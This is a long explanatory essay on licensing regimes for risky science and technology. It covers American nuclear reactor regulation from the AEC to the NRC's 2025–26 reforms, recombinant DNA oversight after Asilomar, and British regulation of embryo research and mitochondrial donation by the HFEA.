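After the Second World War the United States kept nuclear technology out of private hands. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the country's nuclear materials and reactors to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors if they held an AEC licence. Congress also told the AEC to encourage a nuclear industry, so the officials promoting reactors to utilities also judged whether those reactors were safe.

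The conflict showed within two years. A group of utilities planned an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie south of Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers wrote in 1956 that nobody yet knew enough to be confident it could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway and put off the unresolved safety questions until the reactor was ready to operate. Trade unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In dissent, Justice William Douglas warned that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would favour the company over the public. The AEC let the reactor start, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, without harming the public.

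Liability law offered little protection, because insurers would not cover a large reactor accident in full. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident and promised that the government would pay $500 million of it. The same year an AEC study estimated that a worst-case accident could cause $7 billion in property damage.

By the early 1970s critics in Congress and environmental groups no longer trusted the AEC to regulate an industry it was promoting. Public hearings on emergency cooling systems increased their distrust by showing that some of the agency's own experts doubted its safety standards. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

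Britain passed its reactor licensing law after a fire at Windscale, a plutonium factory in Cumberland. In October 1957 operators there heated the graphite core of a reactor to release energy that had built up inside it. Fuel caught fire and burned for days, and radioactive iodine drifted over the surrounding farms. Officials had farmers pour away milk from about 500 square kilometres. Harold Macmillan's government published a summary of the inquiry and kept the full report secret for 30 years.

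Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in 1959, partly to prepare for a growing civil nuclear industry. The Act required a government licence for a reactor site and led to a new inspectorate, but it exempted the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. Windscale came under licensing in 1971, after a new state company took it over, and the authority's remaining sites followed in 1990.

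### How a reactor gets its licence

The traditional American route has two steps, a construction permit and then an operating licence. To get the permit, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis, which describes the design and site and works through possible accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. NRC staff review it, an independent committee of engineers advises the agency, and the agency studies the environmental effects and holds a hearing. The company then builds the plant and submits a final safety analysis to get the operating licence. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* also describes a second route, with one combined licence for construction and operation. Inspectors then check that the finished plant matches the approved design before the company loads fuel.

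The combined licence, introduced in 1989, addressed the industry's complaint that a utility could build a plant and then lose everything at the second step. Douglas had feared the opposite, that money already spent would push regulators towards approval. Utilities drew their conclusion from Shoreham on Long Island, where a utility finished a plant costing more than $5 billion, but local officials insisted that nobody could evacuate the area in an emergency. The NRC eventually granted a full operating licence in 1989, but the plant closed without ever selling power commercially.

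Part of the safety argument is numerical. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the combinations of failures that could damage the core, then estimate how often each would happen from the failure records of pumps, valves and other parts. The NRC's benchmark is a core-damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. With about 94 American reactors in operation, a fleet exactly at that limit would have one damaged core about every 106 years:

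94 reactors × 1/10,000 per reactor per year ≈ 0.0094 per year

Britain puts more of the burden on the operator, which must show in a written safety case that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the inspectorate's successor, attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence. It can also set hold points, such as the first loading of fuel, which the operator cannot pass without the regulator's consent.

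The NRC inspects a plant throughout its life. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, it stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power site. They work there full time, can enter almost any area unannounced, and watch the operators in the control room. The agency normally moves them after seven years at most, to keep them from growing too close to the staff. This gives the NRC much better information than the Home Office gets from a one-day audit, but it needs several full-time officials for each site.

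Research reactors face lighter rules than power plants. The NRC licenses about 30 of them, mostly at universities, and many produce a tiny fraction of a power plant's heat. The 1954 Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation needed for safety and security, so that research can flourish. Research reactors have no resident inspectors, and the NRC visits every year or two. They still need permission in advance. Abilene Christian University in Texas applied in 2022 to build a small molten-salt research reactor and received a construction permit in 2024. The permit did not allow the university to run the reactor.

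### Delay, cost and the overhaul of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order noted that the government had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two new reactors had entered commercial operation since then (POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*). It blamed slow reviews and the NRC's hourly fees for applicants, which it suggested gave the agency a reason to take its time. The NRC must now decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to extend the life of existing ones within 12 (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)).

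The two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, are poor evidence that licence reviews are the main obstacle to new reactors. The NRC took just under four years to grant their combined licence in 2012. Their owners then took more than eleven years to bring both into service, at a cost of over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. An instant licensing decision would have saved less than a third of the time between application and service.

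Regulation can also raise costs during construction, because builders must document every safety-related part and get approval for many design changes. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in American plant costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Preparing an application can be expensive too. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for the NRC, though that included engineering it would have needed anyway.

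Congress had already pushed the NRC in the same direction with the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024. Trump went further in his order, asking the agency to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. This restores some of the mix of duties that Congress separated in 1974. Trump also weakened the agency's independence from the White House by dismissing a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

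The order also told the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. One is the assumption that every dose, however small, adds proportionately to the risk of cancer. The other is that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already within the legal limit. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, the NRC dropped that phrase from Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors, which it finalised in March 2026. The agency said its general radiation rules were sufficient. Part 53 also makes probabilistic risk assessment central to the safety argument and lets applicants propose their own risk measures.

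By the order's first anniversary, the NRC was making decisions faster. It had granted TerraPower a permit to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, and had renewed 18 operating licences. It renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months. But TerraPower had applied in March 2024, more than a year before the order, and the renewals kept existing plants open.

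The NRC was still rewriting its rules in October 2026, when it finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The change lets companies reuse test data from Department of Energy and military reactor projects, but applicants must still explain how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor (ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*). The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics feared that the NRC would rely on data that might be secret and on the judgement of agencies that want the reactors built. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently.

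A rule published on 3 November shortened the hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence, with most new reactors on an 18-month schedule. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC dropped a proposal to limit the role of non-lawyer representatives, which would have made it harder for local groups to take part. The rule applies only to proceedings announced from 3 December.

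The largest proposal, a 553-page revision of reactor licensing, seemed likely to miss the order's 23 November deadline. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in July that he expected the commission to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

The agency is also trying to work faster with fewer experienced people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

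## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 2001

In 1977 the US Congress considered licensing genetic engineering, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, but it had dropped the idea by the end of 1978. Scientists themselves had warned about the research, and its main funder was already enforcing safety rules. Britain and Australia also began with voluntary arrangements but later turned them into law.

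Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 researchers found that one enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A scientist could splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copied the frog gene every time it divided. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, which geneticists had studied for decades and which also lives in the human gut.

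Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned in 1971 to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard of the plan from one of Berg's students, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the second step. The worry spread over the next two years, until a conference of specialists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazard (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The Academy asked Berg to lead the work.

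In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. No law required compliance, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the moratorium.

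### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg chose the guests, most of them molecular biologists. When a British bacteriologist asked the members of one panel whether they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter.

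On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might write the rules. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975, thought this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

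The meeting's most original contribution was biological containment. Besides keeping bacteria behind walls and filters, researchers would use strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

### The NIH guidelines

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the day after Asilomar and adopted the meeting's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. It then spent most of the year writing detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. The NIH had not yet completed the environmental study that federal law required, and opponents sued. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the NIH hurried because the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists" and some towns were threatening to regulate or ban the work themselves.

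The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment:

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory, with more special equipment |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |
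| EK1 | K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved plasmids or viruses |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12, with laboratory data showing that it rarely survives |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals and people |

Each type of experiment needed a combination of the two. To clone random fragments of primate DNA, for example, a scientist could use a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. The EK2 standard allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to keep the inserted DNA alive under conditions like those outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size could leave about ten survivors:

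10^9 cells × 1/10^8 = 10 cells

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built a strain to meet the standard. It depended on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and both sunlight and bile killed it.

The guidelines banned some experiments, such as deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. The RAC reviewed data on weakened strains and advised on the riskiest proposals, and the NIH director made the final decision. The RAC began with 14 scientists, added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976, and grew to 25 voting members after 1978. Each university also had a biosafety committee, which from 1978 had to include at least two people from outside the institution. Fredrickson writes that scientists at first resisted local control, then complained about delays when every change to a project needed NIH approval.

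For scientists with NIH grants, the NIH guidelines were close to a licence, because some experiments could not begin until officials agreed. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their funding, but they committed no crime, and the rules didn't bind privately funded laboratories. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and began again with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

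### Why Congress did not create a regulator

Drug companies were beginning to use the technique, and the NIH could not make them follow its guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law extending the guidelines to industry. Congress considered 16 bills that year, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

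Senator Edward Kennedy's bill was the most ambitious. *Legislating the Laboratories*, a newspaper article by Sullivan from that summer, describes an 11-member commission, appointed by the president, that would license the research and send inspectors. Six members had to be people who had never worked in biological research, and the other five could have no financial interest in recombinant DNA. The commission could revoke a laboratory's licence and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account. A milder House bill left regulation to the health secretary, advised by a 17-member committee, and let local committees carry out inspections.

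Scientists lobbied hard against the Senate bill. That summer 277 participants in two research conferences signed protests saying that nobody had found any actual danger. Many researchers initially supported the House bill because they thought the alternative was a patchwork of local rules. Universities wanted a federal law that would override those rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support for one House bill when an amendment weakened this protection, and that a committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Other supporters of a federal law wanted to let towns set stricter standards.

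New evidence on risk helped the opponents. In June 1977 about 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that K-12 "cannot be converted into an epidemic pathogen" by inserting DNA. They had several reasons:

- K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and was poorly adapted to the gut. In tests on human volunteers, it had failed to establish itself.
- Causing an epidemic takes many abilities, including attaching to the gut, resisting the body's defences and spreading to other people. An experiment usually added one gene or less.
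- Researchers had shown that they could weaken K-12 further. Curtiss, who had supported the moratorium and once argued for tighter limits, now thought that the strain was harmless.

In the same year, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*.

The Falmouth finding was strong but narrow. It addressed whether one strain, K-12, could cause an epidemic, and left some doubt about whether K-12 could pass new genes to hardier gut bacteria. Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, argues that scientists presented a limited agreement as a general verdict of safety while trying to defeat legislation. The NIH did hold further meetings on animal viruses and plant diseases. It also funded an experiment to test whether bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse cancer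 virus could infect mice, which opponents tried to block in court. The mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, but that result came after Congress had lost interest.

The guidelines gave Congress a third reason not to act. Other federal funders had adopted them, so the rules covered most university research, and legislators could wait to see whether industry followed. Kennedy abandoned his own bill in the autumn of 1977. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a more modest House proposal that would have applied the NIH's safety requirements to everyone for two years, but that proposal also failed.

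Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, suggest another reason, which is that the benefits were becoming visible. In September 1978 scientists announced that they had made human insulin using recombinant bacteria. Kennedy's bill had already collapsed, but the news probably helped to prevent a revival of the bills. Lobbying and new evidence probably mattered more, and their effects are hard to separate because many of the same scientists did the lobbying and produced the evidence.

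Without a law, the NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme, and by 1983, 51 had registered their biosafety committees. Some sent in production plans for review. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and revised them about every three months after that, exempting whole classes of experiments and lowering the containment levels for others. By the 1990s much of the RAC's work concerned gene therapy, which also needed the FDA's permission. In 1996 the NIH proposed abolishing the committee (*Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996), but in 1997 it kept a smaller version and gave up its own power to approve gene therapy trials.

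### Places that did pass laws

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), regulated recombinant DNA research when Congress would not. Mayor Alfred Vellucci feared that something might crawl out of a laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to Time's *Doomsday*. In 1976 the city council asked both universities to halt P3 and P4 work and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Talbot reports that none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additional restrictions.

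The council made those terms law in February. The city's rules, which also cover private companies, require a permit and give a standing committee oversight of the work, making them a local licence of the kind Congress rejected. They did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The residents' board showed that people new to the subject could reach a decision most researchers accepted, although it chose rules much like those scientists had already written.

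Britain set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976. Its members included scientists, trade unionists and public representatives. The unions had seats because the government saw the risk as mainly to laboratory staff. The Americans had written a long code that assigned a containment level to each type of experiment, whereas the British group started with minimum rules and developed them case by case. From 1978, regulations under a workplace safety law required laboratories to notify the group and the Health and Safety Executive before starting, a system of registration with expert advice. In 1984 a committee within the Health and Safety Executive replaced the group. Later regulations, which followed European law, were stricter, and by 2000 laboratories needed written consent before starting the most dangerous classes of work.

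Australia also relied for years on an advisory committee and the threat of lost funding. By the late 1990s the public was arguing about genetically modified crops and food as well as laboratory bacteria, and Parliament passed the Gene Technology Act 2000. The Act, which took effect in June 2001, created a Gene Technology Regulator, an independent official with power to license, inspect and prosecute. The required permission depends on the risk:

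1. Some very low-risk work is exempt from licensing.
2. For other low-risk work, the laboratory's biosafety committee assesses the experiment and the institution notifies the regulator.
3. Higher-risk laboratory work needs a licence, which the regulator can grant only after preparing a risk assessment and a plan for managing the risks.
4. Releasing an organism into the environment also needs a licence, and the regulator must consult the public first.

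The regulator must refuse a licence unless satisfied that the applicant can manage the risks to people and the environment. Unlike the harm-benefit test for British animal experiments, this decision does not take expected benefits into account. Working without a required licence can bring up to two years in prison, or five if the work causes or is likely to cause significant damage.

### Did self-regulation work?

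Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years without demonstrating any actual hazard. This is reassuring about the technique, but it is weak evidence that the precautions worked. The NIH relaxed them repeatedly and no disaster followed, so the scientists of 1974 had probably overestimated the danger. Asilomar therefore provides little evidence of how self-regulation would handle a real hazard.

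The moratorium itself is better evidence, because scientists in competing laboratories stopped valuable work for seven months though no law required it. But by early 1976 their agreement was weakening, and the NIH had to replace it with conditions on grants. Self-regulation lasted because one funder paid for most of the research. It constrained companies less, since they could choose whether to join the NIH scheme.

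Critics also object to what the organisers left out. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, notes that the 1975 meeting dealt with accidental escapes and excluded deliberate misuse. The organisers also set aside the ethics of altering human genes. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme that involved members of its Asilomar delegation. An American licensing law could not have stopped that programme, but it might have dealt better with a conflict of interest that Cobb also describes. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Public knowledge of the application would have made the scientists' restraint look self-serving. Kennedy's bill would have kept people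 with such interests off its commission.

Excluding the public may have had a longer effect. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually "engendered reactive distrust". Campaign groups that oppose self-regulation made a similar case in a statement that GMWatch published for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025.

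About 300 people, including artists, social scientists and Indigenous representatives, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They began with a mock burial of that meeting on the beach. They produced 27 "entreaties" on subjects such as biological weapons and AI in biotechnology, rather than one consensus statement. Each entreaty needed support from only about a tenth of those present.

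Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this made the results more honest about disagreement but harder to use. In 1975 the scientists promised to take particular precautions, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The entreaties call on others to act and don't commit their signatories to anything. Cobb is more sympathetic and sees the entreaties as starting points for later debate. He also notes that the meeting hardly discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had put them on the agenda.

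## Embryo research and fertility clinics in Britain, 1978 to the present

British scientists who worked on human embryos also spent several years under a voluntary authority, but unlike the American scientists who spliced genes, they campaigned for a law. In 1985 a large majority in the House of Commons had supported a bill that would have ended their research, and strict licensing seemed safer to them than waiting for another such bill.

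The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. The gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, the physiologist Robert Edwards and the embryologist Jean Purdy had taken an egg from her mother, fertilised it in a laboratory dish and placed the embryo in the womb. Clinics soon began creating more embryos than they could safely place in one patient, which left the rest in the laboratory. No British statute covered these embryos, so a scientist could freeze them, experiment on them or throw them away without official permission.

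### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend a policy. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, and advocates of AI regulation now often cite it as a model. In its report of July 1984 the committee proposed a statutory authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research, with criminal penalties for anyone who worked without a licence. It also proposed a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

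The members disagreed about when an embryo becomes a person, and thought scientific facts alone could not settle the matter. They asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. They concluded that it had a "special status", so the law should protect it, though less than it protects a child. In his 2024 speech *The Embryo and the Regulator*, the regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, traced that status to the embryo's potential to become a person. He described the result as a bargain in which scientists and doctors could do their work as long as the state regulated it tightly.

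The bargain required a time limit, although the committee accepted that embryos develop continuously and that no stage is more important than another. It chose 14 days mainly because of the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears on about the 15th day and marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, and most of its cells will become the placenta and other supporting tissue. If an embryo could still become two people, it is hard to argue that it is already one particular individual. The embryo also has no nerve cells at that stage, so it cannot feel pain.

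A limit set in days also has a practical advantage, because an inspector can tell whether a laboratory has broken it, even though the difference between 14 days and 15 may not matter much morally.

Three members rejected all research on embryos. Four more would have allowed it only on embryos left over from treatment, so the proposal to let scientists create embryos for research passed by nine votes to seven. Critics outside the committee attacked the argument from twins, pointing out that each half of a divided flatworm can grow into a whole worm, yet nobody concludes that there was no worm to begin with. They were right that twinning does not prove that an early embryo lacks moral importance. The committee's case for 14 days rests more on the need for some enforceable limit and on the embryo's inability to feel anything before then.

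The Australian state of Victoria legislated first. Its Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act 1984 allowed IVF only in approved hospitals, required a standing committee's approval for experiments on embryos, and barred scientists from creating embryos for research. It came six years before the British Act of 1990, although the British regulator has described the British Act as the first law of its kind in the world. Britain does seem to have been the first country to create a permanent agency devoted to the field.

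### Powell's bill and the Voluntary Licensing Authority

Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to create or possess an embryo except to help a named woman have a child. This would in effect have banned embryo research. Even for treatment, the woman's doctors would have needed the health secretary's written permission. In February 1985 the Commons gave the bill a second reading by 238 votes to 66. Its opponents used up the available time through parliamentary procedure, and it failed that June.

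The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and the Medical Research Council, which had refused to fund Steptoe and Edwards in 1971, responded to the threat by setting up the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. The authority had scientific and lay members. It wrote guidelines based on Warnock's proposals, visited clinics and laboratories, and approved those that met its standards. It had no legal force, so if a clinic put more embryos into patients than the guidelines allowed, the authority could withdraw its approval, but the clinic could carry on.

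Unlike the drug companies that had obeyed Britain's voluntary committee in the 1960s, many IVF clinics did not depend on the National Health Service (NHS) for business, because they were private and dealt directly with patients. In 1989 the authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to emphasise that it was a temporary substitute for a law.

Ministers moved slowly because the subject divided their own party. They held a consultation, published a plan in 1987, and then offered Parliament a bill with two alternative clauses, one allowing embryo research under licence and one banning it. Scientists and patients had meanwhile founded a campaign group, Progress, to explain what the research was for. On 19 April 1990 a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported the first pregnancies in which doctors had tested the embryos before transfer, so that couples could avoid passing on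 a serious disease that affects boys. Four days later the Commons voted for research by 364 to 193.

Opposition had fallen only from 238 to 193 votes, while support had risen from 66 to 364. This suggests that most of the change came from MPs who had stayed away in 1985 or entered Parliament later, rather than from MPs who changed their minds. The Hammersmith results and the promise of a strict regulator probably helped, but the votes alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over licensing in August 1991.

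### What the licence requires

The Act makes it an offence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The main kinds of licence appear below, with figures from the HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025).

| Licence | What it allows | Longest term | Establishments, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, usually with storage | Creating embryos and placing them in patients | Five years, in practice four | 107 |
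| Storage only | Freezing and keeping eggs, sperm or embryos | Five years, in practice four | 15 |
| Research | One project on human embryos | Three years | 19 |

Each licence names a "person responsible", who answers for everything that happens under it, including the suitability of the staff and equipment. That person cannot share or delegate the role. A separate licence holder may be a hospital trust, a company or an individual.

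A research project must serve one of the purposes listed in the Act. These cover serious disease, infertility, miscarriage, inherited conditions, contraception and, since 2001, knowledge of how embryos develop. The applicant must also convince the HFEA that the project needs human embryos and could not use animal embryos or stem cells instead. This differs from the harm-benefit test for animal experiments because Parliament decided which aims can justify using embryos. The regulator decides whether a project has such an aim and whether it could be achieved another way.

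The team must also have consent from the people whose eggs and sperm produced the embryos. These people consent to a named project and can change their minds until the scientists use the embryo. Once an ethics committee has approved the project, the HFEA sends the proposal to outside scientists for peer review, and its inspectors examine the laboratory.

A licence committee of seven HFEA board members, rather than the inspectors, decides every application for a new research licence, along with the more difficult cases from clinics. Panels of three staff members handle routine cases. The board has a lay chair, eight other lay members and five professionals, according to the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026), and the chair of the licence committee is a retired bishop. In 2025–26 a licensing decision took an average of 60 working days from the inspection, against a limit of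 80.

Research teams must report every year how many embryos they created, used or disposed of. Inspectors must visit licensed premises at least once every two years. Working without a licence carries up to two years in prison. No licence can permit keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit, so doing that carries up to ten years. The limit comes sooner if the primitive streak appears before 14 days, and time in a freezer does not count.

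An applicant who is refused a licence can appeal to a committee of outsiders, then to a second one. An HFEA decision to change or remove a licence usually has no effect until the appeals finish, but a suspension takes effect at once.

### Editing the genes of embryos

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, asked the HFEA to renew her research licence and extend it to CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point and can disable a gene. She wanted to learn which genes an embryo needs in its first week, starting with OCT4. Her team would inject CRISPR into newly fertilised eggs donated by IVF patients, watch the embryos for up to seven days, compare them with unedited ones, and then destroy them.

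The licence committee met in January 2016. It had to decide whether the work would increase knowledge of embryo development, a purpose the Act allowed, and whether Niakan needed human embryos to do it. Mice were a poor substitute because their early development differs from ours. Peer reviewers supported the application, and the committee approved it on condition that no editing began until a research ethics committee had also agreed. The HFEA announced the decision on 1 February, less than five months after the application. The HFEA's later accounts date the licence to 2015, the year Niakan applied.

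In 2017 Niakan's team reported that human embryos without a working OCT4 gene usually failed to form a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the womb. Mouse embryos without the gene develop further.

Britain needed no new law for the experiment, even though the tool did not exist when Parliament passed the Act in 1990. The Act controls what researchers do with embryos and for what purpose, but mostly leaves decisions about technique to the regulator. It is much stricter about treatment. Doctors may not place an embryo in a woman if anyone has altered its nuclear DNA, which carries nearly all of a person's genes.

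### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have a small amount of their own DNA. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's egg and replace it with the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, before or just after fertilisation. The child has the parents' nuclear genes and the donor's mitochondria.

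A clinic that wants to use an ordinary new technique can ask the HFEA to authorise it. According to *The regulation of scientific developments*, a 2022 HFEA discussion paper, the regulator's committees consider whether the technique is safe and effective. If they approve it, any licensed clinic may use it under its licence, and clinics must send the HFEA data for an initial two years. The HFEA can then withdraw the authorisation. Mitochondrial donation could not take this route because it changes what children inherit, which the Act forbade.

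In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to make an exception by regulations, which both Houses would have to approve. Between 2011 and 2014 a panel of scientists convened by the HFEA reviewed the evidence several times, and the HFEA also ran a public consultation. Opponents argued that daughters would pass the change on to later generations and that nobody could know the long-term effects. Supporters replied that only about 37 of a person's 20,000 or so genes would come from the donor, and that some families would otherwise lose one child after another. In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords then approved them too.

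The HFEA did not let clinics apply to offer mitochondrial donation until December 2016, when it judged the evidence strong enough, and it licensed the Newcastle Fertility Centre in March 2017. Each patient also needs separate approval from the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee. The committee must find a particular risk that her eggs or embryos carry the mitochondrial fault, and a significant risk that a child with the fault would develop serious disease.

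In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven of the 22 women who had undergone the procedure had given birth to eight babies, all healthy at birth. The level of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood was at least 95% lower than in the mother's fertilised egg for six of them, and 77% to 88% lower for the other two. The HFEA's scientific advisers discussed the results that October (HFEA, *Minutes of Authority meeting*, 2025), and its committee approved three more applications in 2025–26. Eight children are too few to settle whether the procedure is safe in the long term, especially as the proportion of faulty DNA can change as a child grows. The Act does not require clinics to follow up the children they help to create.

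The caution had other drawbacks. The regulations permit only two techniques, so a clinic could not use a better one unless Parliament voted again. The public also learned little for years. The first births became known in 2023 only because a newspaper made a freedom of information request, and the HFEA gave the number as "fewer than five" to protect the families' privacy.

### Staff, money and sanctions

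The HFEA employed 88 staff and regulated 136 active clinics and research establishments at the end of March 2026. The Home Office regulates about as many animal research establishments with less than half the staff. This comparison somewhat overstates the HFEA's staffing advantage, because many of its staff do other work, such as keeping the national register of donors and of children born from treatment. In 2025–26 the HFEA carried out 92 inspections and put three new licence applications and 50 renewals to its committees. Its published workload figures count applications but not refusals.

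The HFEA's operating income was £6.8 million. About 85% of its funding came from fees and bank interest, and the rest from the health department. Most of the fees depend on the number of treatments, and in January 2026 the HFEA (2026) told clinics that it planned to charge £115 to £120 for each IVF cycle from April. IVF patients, most of whom pay for their own care, therefore bear most of the cost of a regulator that also oversees embryo research. The arrangement is fragile, and the regulator ended 2025–26 in deficit after clinics carried out fewer treatments than expected and its IT costs rose.

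The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) makes 15 proposals to change the regulator's own statute, several of them about sanctions. The HFEA cannot fine a clinic, and it can suspend a licence or add conditions to it only if it has, or suspects it has, grounds to revoke the licence. Clinics that fall below standard may therefore continue to do so for longer, and closing one would disrupt patients' treatment.

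The HFEA wants the power to impose fines and to act earlier. Some respondents to its consultation thought that rich clinics would treat fines as a business expense or pass them on to patients. The HFEA answered that fines had improved compliance in other industries. It could have added that clinics now have little to fear from a moderate offence, since they know it is reluctant to shut them down.

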